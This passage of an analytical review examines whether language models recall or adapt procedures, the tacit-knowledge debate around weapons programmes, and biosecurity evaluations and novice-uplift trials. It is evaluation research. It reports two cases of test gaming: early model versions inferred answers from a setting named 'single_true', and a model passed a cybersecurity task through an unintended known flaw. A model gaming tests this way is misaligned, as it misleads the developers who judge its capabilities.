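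The annotators found all but eight of the 247 ingredients by name in at least one of the web recipes. A targeted search then found recipes containing each of those eight, such as the mustard in the coleslaw. The steps matched less well. A given step appeared in a given web recipe in the same wording 34% of the time and in different wording another 25%.

Kvapil and Fajčík suspect that Mixtral uses only ingredients it has seen in training. Their evidence can't establish this, because a human cook's coleslaw would probably also contain only ingredients that appear in some coleslaw recipe online. They did not make the kind of comparison with unseen recipes that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call for. They also matched ingredients only by name, and did not check whether the quantities agreed or whole passages came from a single source. Their results are therefore as consistent with a model that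 has learned what usually goes into a dish as with one that has stored particular recipes.

### Shared wording in methods sections

Repetition is the property of a text that most encourages recall, so without direct tests, we can at least ask whether written procedures are repeated. Scientific papers certainly repeat each other. *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications* (Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues, 2021) collects 91 million cases of reused text from 4.2 million papers. The cases range from eight-word overlaps to near-duplicate papers, and the great majority are legitimate.

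Methods sections are the most repetitive part of biomedical papers. *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications* (Sun, Errami and colleagues, 2010) compared the paragraphs of about 72,000 biomedical papers. Closely similar paragraphs were 3.6 times as frequent in methods sections as in introductions, and 5.8 times as frequent as in results.

Part of the reason is that standard techniques leave little room for varied wording. *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* quotes a director at Elsevier, a publisher, as saying there are only so many ways to "describe how to run a gel", a routine technique for separating molecules. Journals tolerate some of this repetition. In *Text recycling* (O'Boyle, Rodgers and colleagues, 2026), the editors of a biology journal accept limited reuse of an author's own methods wording, but they want authors to cite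 an earlier paper rather than copy large sections from it. Such citations leave the details in another document, which is one way gaps arise in published methods.

However, papers mostly repeat sentences and seldom whole procedures. *An observational analysis of the trope* (White, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2022) examined the statistical methods sections of 111,731 papers in *PLOS ONE*. A third of the papers shared at least one exact sentence with another paper, but only 0.47% copied the entire section. About 11% contained a close match to the sentence "a p-value < 0.05 was considered statistically significant".

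Even stock sentences vary in their details. Of 6,844 papers that mentioned the software GraphPad Prism, only 263 used the standard sentence about it almost unchanged. The version number and the company's location commonly varied. White and colleagues studied descriptions of statistics, not laboratory work, but bread recipes follow the same pattern.

Reuse can also create more copies of the details. In Sun and colleagues' sample, similar methods paragraphs came from papers with a common author nearly twice as often as from papers without one. A research group that uses the same technique for years may publish the same quantities in paper after paper. Since the first few copies matter most for recall, a handful of such papers might be enough for a model to learn the numbers along with the wording, though nobody seems to have tested this.

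### Fixed wording and specific details

Suppose a model is reciting 45 tokens of a bread recipe. Forty are fixed wording, and the model gets each right with probability 0.98. The other five are specific details (the amounts of flour, water and yeast, the oven temperature and the baking time), and the model gets each right with probability 0.3. For simplicity, assume that one mistake does not make another more likely.

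On average, the model gets 40 × 0.98 + 5 × 0.3 = 40.7 tokens right, or about 90% of the passage. The chance that all five details are right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

| Result of one attempt | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 40 of the 45 tokens are right | 82% |
| All 40 tokens of fixed wording are right | 45% |
| All five details are right | 0.24% |
| The whole passage is right | 0.11% |

A reproduced procedure can score high on similarity to the original and still be useless. If a test allows five wrong tokens, about four attempts in five pass as near-verbatim copies. But only about one attempt in 400 has the correct set of quantities, and the average attempt gets three or four of the five details wrong.

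Exact matching is stricter, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The model reproduces the whole passage correctly about once in 900 attempts, just above the one-in-a-thousand threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books. A researcher can identify the correct attempt by comparing it with the original, but someone who needs the recipe sees hundreds of fluent versions with different quantities and can't tell from the text alone which one is the original.

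A wrong detail does not always ruin the result. Bread will turn out fine in an oven that is ten degrees too hot, and an experienced baker would notice far too much yeast. The calculation measures recall of one particular recipe, but other quantities may also make a decent loaf.

The details may also be easier to recall than the example assumes, because they often depend on one another. For example, a recipe with more flour needs more water. If the first detail is distinctive enough to identify the recipe, the model may give each of the other four a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting all five right would then rise from 0.24% to about 20%.

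The distinction between wording and quantities disappears for a famous procedure that thousands of websites have copied without changes. If the copies agree on the quantities, these recur as reliably as the verbs, so they are fixed wording for the model too. If the model has a 0.99 probability of getting each detail right, it gets all five right about 95% of the time.

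## How much of a working procedure is in the written text?

A model that recites a published procedure perfectly gives the reader only what is in the text, which is often not enough to repeat the work.

The clearest measurement of the shortfall comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which tried between 2013 and 2020 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone. The team needed few clarifications from the original authors for 17 experiments, some for 77, a moderate number for 60, and what it classed as strong or extreme clarification for 39.

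The papers mostly left out specific details. One experiment in the mildest group lacked catalogue numbers for its materials, the density of the cells at one stage and some instrument settings. One in the worst group also lacked the number of cells to inject and the exact days on which to take measurements. A model that recited these papers perfectly would leave out the same details.

When asked for help, the authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or never replied. The team wrote detailed plans for 87 experiments and had other scientists review them. Even so, 67% of these plans needed changes once laboratory work began. The team could make only 41% of the changes, and it finished 50 experiments.

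The "none of 193" result applies to exact repetition. The team was testing other people's findings, so it needed the same materials, and for 136 experiments it had to ask for some that were neither on sale nor in a public repository. Someone who only wants a procedure to work can often substitute other materials. Research papers are also written to report a result, and other documents, such as protocol collections, do more to teach the method.

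### Know-how that nobody writes down

Some of these gaps exist because the authors knew a number and didn't print it. Others exist because the authors could not have written the missing part down, or did not know it mattered. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, list three kinds that researchers commonly distinguish:

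- *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could put into words but usually hasn't, or has put somewhere hard to find. A baker may know that her oven runs hot and never mention it in the recipe.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the feel of dough that has had enough kneading.
- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise, as the night shift in a large bakery does.

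The classic study of the problem, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), concerns a harmless device. In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, and other laboratories tried to build their own. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists involved and found nobody who had got the laser to work from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved between them. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

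Some of the gaps in the published articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for anyone else to do it. The builders also didn't fully understand their own device. One group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Collins (2001) later described how a visitor can pick up an important habit without the visitor or the host noticing, and added that much of this knowledge becomes explicit as a field matures.

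In one episode from the laser study, however, the instructions required more skill than the task did. One laboratory received equations for the shape of a metal part, got the impression that it had to be cut very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another laboratory filed the part roughly to shape from a template, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

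### The argument from weapons programmes

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the historical record that weapons programmes that obtained another country's plans did not finish much sooner than the original programme, as they should have if written instructions were enough. They conclude that if a generation of designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

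The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* retells the main cases. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the United States, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

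These cases don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war, which it would have had to do whatever documents it had. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a journal of the US intelligence services, gives a better comparison. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of the first, but their first two tests failed. Even this case doesn't fully isolate the effect, because the new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs.

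For biological weapons, the fullest account is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former staff of the American and Soviet programmes. It concludes that such weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely perform as expected, however much a state invests. A later article by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet institute that designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production site. The staff there could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. They took five years to produce it, much of that time spent adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, conditions and people, and the result still differed from the original.

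Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes from this that a protocol is never universal, because it leaves out whatever its authors could take for granted in their own laboratory, and that no individual holds all the necessary knowledge. Some of that knowledge exists only while a team works together, and secret programmes tend to be organised in ways that make learning harder.

Dennis draws a weaker conclusion from similar history. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge, which he calls a "show slower", makes a programme fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop it.

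### The reply from SecureBio

Jia and colleagues, who between them and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience, object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They arrange these skills by how long a novice needs to learn them:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques, such as measuring out small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
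| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the foundational skills, so inexperience offers much less protection than policymakers assume. They argue that novices can acquire those skills because training material is easy to find, competence takes weeks to develop, and many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

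Some of the essay's evidence is strong. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures are good evidence that the skills are common, but they don't measure how fast someone learns them alone, because most of these people had teachers, teammates and equipped laboratories. The essay also mentions teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Their experience is more relevant, but people hear only about the ones who succeeded.

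How useful a protocol's text is depends heavily on how much error the procedure tolerates. Suppose two bread recipes each leave out six details, and a novice has to guess each one. If the first recipe tolerates error well and each guess is good enough with probability 0.9, the first loaf succeeds 53% of the time. If the second tolerates little error and the probability is 0.3, the novice succeeds about once in 1,400 loaves.

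### Facts and definitions

Much of the disagreement is about how to define tacit knowledge, a concept that Revill and Jefferson, who study the same debate, call "disparately conceptualised". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes some analysts for defining it too narrowly, as laboratory tips that anyone could write down, while Jia and colleagues object to definitions so broad that they include holding a pipette. Neither side believes that a novice can read a protocol and immediately carry it out like an expert, or denies that people can learn basic technique with practice.

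Whether a skill is tacit can also change over time. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

The factual disagreement is about what a harmful result requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes complete weapons programmes, in which production, testing and delivery each need their own expertise. Jia and colleagues describe a non-expert who follows laboratory protocols. A state that wants a reliable weapon made to a specification may need years of expert judgment that someone willing to accept a crude result does not. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nothing in their research rules out a crude nuclear device assembled fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts.

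The best-known attempt at a biological attack by a group outside government was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had an estimated billion dollars and its own microbiologists, but the attack harmed nobody. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* attributes the failure to a lack of experience with the particular steps. A reader with laboratory experience replied beneath the essay that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that other groups might not be. This single failure fits both explanations, so it can't settle which is right.

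The two sides also disagree about how much error the relevant protocols tolerate, which is an experimental question. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers, though it notes an analysis according to which they are overstated. The history of state programmes is weak evidence here because those programmes were attempting something harder.

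### What a model could add to the text

A model that only recites a procedure fills none of these gaps, but one that can explain and troubleshoot it may fill some, depending on the kind of gap.

Omitted details are the easiest gaps to fill. When one of the cancer papers gave no detailed protocol for a stage, the replicating laboratory used its own standard approach. A model can similarly propose the value that most comparable documents use, which requires general knowledge of the field but no memory of the particular paper. This fails when the original procedure depends on an unusual value, and the model's answer may sound just as confident when it is wrong.

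Weak tacit knowledge is the next most accessible, because by definition someone could write it down, and for common failures someone usually has. A copied troubleshooting guide would contain the answer, but a novice starts from a symptom, such as a loaf that collapsed in the oven, and doesn't know which page describes it. Helping the novice requires matching the symptom to a cause, which is a different ability from continuing a passage after its opening words.

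Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that novices can't tell good advice from bad, and that even correct advice is only more text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives the first point some support. It found that both wrong advice from the models and poor bench skills held novices back in a 2025 trial. But the wrong advice is a weakness of particular models, and better ones can reduce it. The second point holds mainly for somatic knowledge. Olvera gives the example of the instruction to "pipette gently", which means something different depending on the liquid, the volume and the instrument. A model can tell a novice what to watch for, but the novice still has to practise.

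Machines may eventually take over some of that practice. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments, so the person making the request needs less skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of its breakdowns. Communal knowledge is even harder to supply, although a simple enough task may not require any.

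A novice who guesses all six details of the fussy bread recipe afresh each time needs about 1,400 loaves on average. If a model could correctly identify one wrong detail after each failure, so that the novice had to guess only that one again, the average would fall to about 15. This diagnosis would hardly matter for the forgiving recipe, because the average is already about two loaves. So if Jia and colleagues are right that many protocols are forgiving, the written text helps a novice more than the historical argument implies, whether it comes from a model's memory or from a journal.

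## Do tests of hazardous knowledge measure recall or the ability to adapt?

Hazardous-knowledge tests are question sets or tasks that developers use to judge whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. Older tests mostly ask for facts, which a model can supply from memory. Newer ones give the model the protocol, or are based on an unpublished one, so reciting a document isn't enough to pass. The best models now outscore human experts on several tests of both kinds. None of these tests checks for verbatim recall directly, because a correct answer can use any wording.

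In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) see a similar progression in science tests generally, from knowledge to written procedures to work the model carries out itself.

### Recalling facts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to dangerous knowledge. If the dangerous knowledge were a secret bread recipe, for example, the test might ask what gluten does or how a sourdough starter works.

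According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

High scores can also come from test-taking tricks. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, and random guessing would get 25% of them right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. When they showed three language models only the answer options, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time.

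All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models were probably using the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, which left a "robust" set of 868. A model they trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the robust ones. Even a model trained without documents on the subject got 49% of the removed questions right.

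Using some of the clues may require real knowledge, though. If one option is "salt slows fermentation" and the other three are false statements about bread, a baker can pick the right one without seeing the question. Removing such questions makes the test harder to game but also discards some evidence of what a model knows.

Guessing inflates even the robust scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 43% corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers.

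O'Brien and colleagues' other corrected set has 1,076 fill-in questions. The model receives each question without any options, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for length. The model passes if the right answer is the most probable. The set leaves out 197 questions that make sense only with their options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. This format resembles the completion tests for verbatim recall but is much easier to pass, because the right answer only has to be more probable than three wrong ones.

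WMDP-Bio therefore measures factual knowledge, not the ability to recite a document. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing recitation in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, which asked 11 models to write out whole procedures for common laboratory techniques. An automated grader scored the results against rubrics. The scores rose with the models' general reasoning ability, but this correlation can't show whether the models worked the steps out or recalled them, because stronger models usually also recall more.

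### Finding the error in a published protocol

LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes ProtocolQA, which takes common published protocols, puts a serious error into each, and describes what went wrong as a result. The model has to say how to fix the procedure. BioLP-bench (2024) similarly introduces a critical mistake into a protocol, but measures whether the model can identify the step responsible (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, *BenchBench-Protocol*, 2026).

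A model can solve such problems by recall or by reasoning, and it gets the same score either way. Suppose a bread recipe calls for 70 g of yeast instead of 7 g, and the dough overflows its bowl. A model that remembers the original recipe can spot the changed number, while a model that understands yeast can infer from the overflow that there was too much of it.

OpenAI uses a harder version of ProtocolQA, in which the model writes its own answers to 108 of the questions instead of choosing from a list. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 19 scientists with doctorates took this version. OpenAI set its warning threshold at their 80th percentile score, 54%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41%. Models had largely mastered the multiple-choice version by mid-2025, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in producing an answer rather than recognising one.

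The low score is also some evidence against recall. If the model could recite these common protocols and compare them with the altered versions, it should find most of the errors easily. Either it can't recite them reliably or it doesn't make the comparison.

### Troubleshooting that cannot be looked up

OpenAI suspects that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it looks for tests with unpublished answers.

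The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the essay on tacit knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false one. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing helps far less than on WMDP. SecureBio tested 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

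This strict scoring makes experts look worse than they are. If a question has seven statements and mistakes are independent, an expert who judges 81% of statements correctly gets all seven right on only about 23% of questions, while a model that judges 92% correctly does so on about 56%. So a modest advantage on single statements can more than double the score.

OpenAI built another test, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that are not available online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question described a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test for comparison.

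OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote another 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions that test tacit knowledge directly. The answers are supposed to be familiar only to people who work in the field or have tried the procedure themselves.

These are GPT-6 Astra's results on all four of OpenAI's tests of help for novices:

| Test | Expert threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
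|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 63% |
| Tacit-knowledge questions | 80% | 63% | 90% |

The threshold for the tacit-knowledge questions is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. The other thresholds are roughly the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores.

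The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the answer. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on what the model would have scored without refusing. SecureBio, which also tested the model, leaves refused questions out. On the tacit-knowledge questions, the model answered 38 of 60 correctly and declined or only partly answered about 16, so SecureBio's method would give 86% instead of 90%. OpenAI warns that all such scores may still underestimate a model's ability, because better prompting or further training could raise them.

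Compared with experts, GPT-6 Astra did better on unpublished protocols than on published ones. If its skill came mainly from reciting documents, one would expect the opposite. The two tests differ in other ways, including the kind of errors they contain and the experts who took them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Unpublished protocols prevent a model from succeeding by reciting the protocol in the question, but they don't exclude every form of recall. A protocol that differs from a published one in several steps still shares the remaining steps, and a model may remember general advice from other sources.

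The newest results don't change the picture much. SecureBio measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, its highest score so far, and 57.7% on the second version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses only questions from the second version that need no image. Experts average 21.1% on those, so images don't seem to be why they find the test hard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes but no distinct step up in biology.

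### Changing a protocol that is supplied

BenchBench-Protocol, published in August 2026, gives the model a protocol to adapt, so the model doesn't need to recall one. Sivakumar and colleagues compared 96 published protocols with versions on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work, that scientists had modified for their own experiments. They wrote 149 tasks based on the differences, and at least two experienced scientists reviewed each task.

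In a baking version, the model would receive a recipe for white bread and a question from someone who wants to use rye flour. Rye absorbs more water, so the amount of water, the kneading and the rising time all have to change. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out how a change like this affects the later steps.

A grading model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion and weights the criteria by importance. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and an answer earns 2, 1 and 0 points on them, it gets 8 of 12 possible points, or 67%. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, the highest of nine models, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Claude Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the available credit when it had ten attempts at each task and only the best one counted.

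Recall of the protocol can't explain these scores, because every model was given the text. The models still needed general knowledge, such as how rye behaves, and they could search the internet for it. They did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse when the answer depended on tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach.

The benchmark has no human baseline, so 59.2% may be better or worse than a typical scientist would manage. The scores probably also understate how well models handle routine changes, because Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks. Refusals counted as zero, unlike in OpenAI's and SecureBio's adjusted scores. The benchmark covers ordinary laboratory biology, so it measures an ability that might be misused rather than hazardous knowledge itself.

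### Carrying out a task with tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps. It gives them three biology tasks, each ending in a design or a working program that a computer checks. Two of the tasks, designing short pieces of DNA that fit together and programming a laboratory robot to join them, use well-documented methods. The third is a design task that has potential for misuse and no published method.

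The human comparison group was made up of biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of programming experience. They had up to five hours per task and couldn't use AI.

| Task | Average expert score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|
| DNA design, documented method | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Robot programming, documented method | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Design task without a published method | 0.22 | 0.78 |

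Liu and colleagues conclude that models have a strong grasp of established methods but are weaker at applying their knowledge creatively to new problems. Refusals complicate the comparison, because three of the eight models refused the third task entirely and a fourth refused it more than 90% of the time. But the gap also appears within single models. Of the other four, three had their lowest score on the third task, and one did equally badly on it and the robot task.

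The third task may simply be harder, since models were not unusually weak on this new problem relative to experts. The best model scored about 3.5 times as high as the average expert on it, compared with 3 times on the DNA design and 5 times on the robot programming. Success on the documented tasks also doesn't prove recall, because agents could look up the robot's documentation online and had to write a program for the particular task.

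The experts scored low partly because of the test's format. Liu and colleagues point out that biologists would normally do such work with dedicated design software or by hand, rather than by writing a program. Several experts made coding errors, which are weak evidence of how well they know biology.

In a follow-up experiment, an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs for a real robot to join harmless pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant loaded each program and passed on any error messages. The model typically corrected an error after seeing the message once, and all three experiments produced the right DNA. The success rate was higher than in the simulated test, probably because the model had to keep revising until its program ran. However, the robot handled the liquids, so the assistant didn't have to do delicate work by hand.

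More recent agents can also reconstruct technical work from a written description. In another SecureBio test, agents tried to reproduce biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual biological safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When test questions leak into the training data

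A model may also recall test answers without understanding the problems if the questions and answers appear in its training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, and a fifth of the test has leaked into its training data. If it remembers all the leaked answers, it scores 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 52%. Brueckner and colleagues note that researchers have measured such contamination in public tests.

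Leaked questions don't explain the shortcut results, although WMDP has been public since March 2024 and newer models may well have trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, and it scored highest of the three models tested on the answer options alone. To check whether practice with the format mattered, they also tried further training on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, which raised scores on the robust set by only about two percentage points.

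Leaked background material can help a model even if the test itself stays secret. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity task in which GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the intended software flaw but succeeded with a different, publicly known flaw that it recalled. The model scored 100% on this test, and OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. OpenAI built a second version using only flaws that became public after the model's training data ends.

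Test authors use several other precautions:

- **Keeping questions private.** OpenAI has never published the tacit-knowledge questions, and SecureBio's virologists wrote theirs so that a web search would not find the answers.
- **Using unpublished results.** Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis.
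- **Using raw data.** OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that ask agents to interpret the raw output of routine experiments. Remembering a protocol is little help in reading an ambiguous image.

Information can also leak within the test. In a protein-design test, models had to pick the working variants from groups of five without being told how many worked. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra figured out that there was only one, because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

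Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests kept other researchers from studying the risk or developing ways to reduce it. Readers also have to trust the developer's description of a private test. But a public test gradually becomes less useful as models train on it.

### Do the tests measure real risk?

In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either.

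Critics objected that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. They also argued that ProtocolQA's artificial errors might be unlike those in a real laboratory, and that someone planning harm could read the correct protocol instead. They added that models approached perfect scores on most public tests so quickly that the tests soon stopped distinguishing between models, and that companies described their private tests too vaguely for anyone to tell what the results meant.

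Some of these criticisms apply less now. BenchBench-Protocol uses changes that scientists really made, and OpenAI has published the design, expert baseline and threshold of each of its four tests for help to novices. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, and thought that if a model beat experts on it, the claim that the model could help amateurs was more credible. GPT-6 Astra now scores more than twice the expert average on that test. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its other tests because models may have reached the limit of what those tests can measure.

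Their objection about physical work remains, because no written test can measure hands-on (somatic) tacit knowledge or access to equipment and materials. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't show whether a model improves results in the lab. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of somatic knowledge, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it above other obstacles. But the experts' view is only indirect evidence about novices.

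Test questions also describe the problem better than a novice could. A virologist who writes a troubleshooting question knows which details matter and includes them. A novice baker may report only that a loaf is too dense, and leave out that the kitchen was cold. Helping that baker depends on asking the right questions, a skill that single-answer tests don't measure. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than it seems, even when recall can't explain the score.

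Developers have mostly responded by assuming that the danger is real. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help, but notes that laboratory trials could change that conclusion. According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already treats several of its models as a significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's assessments therefore now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

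Ho and Berg think physical trials with people are probably needed to answer the sceptics, though these can also mislead. A trial may overstate the help a model gives if the task is too simple or the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may understate the help if it ends too soon or the volunteers are less determined than a real attacker.

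## Do people carry out procedures better with a model, and is recall the reason?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models from mid-2025 completed the full set of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, though those with models seem to have got slightly further on most steps. Models from the same period helped much more on tasks done entirely at a computer. No trial separates recall from the other ways a model can help, such as explaining a step, adapting instructions or catching a mistake, so we can only infer how much recall matters from where models helped and what the comparison group could already read.

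The first studies examined only written plans. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked people to plan a hypothetical biological attack, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI ran a similar comparison that year with 50 experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and a written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out.

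### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well novices did hands-on biology work. Active Site, a research nonprofit where most of the team works, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The team recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

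The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

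Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a protocol, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The materials were low-risk, but the tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for all five tasks. The middle three are the core tasks, and the trial's main measure was completing all three.

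| Task | Model and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with a model and five without. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Individual ability also seems to have mattered a great deal. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both. In fact 5% and 7% did, which suggests that the same few capable people succeeded at both, with or without a model.

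The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit on the main measure. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but not against a modest one.

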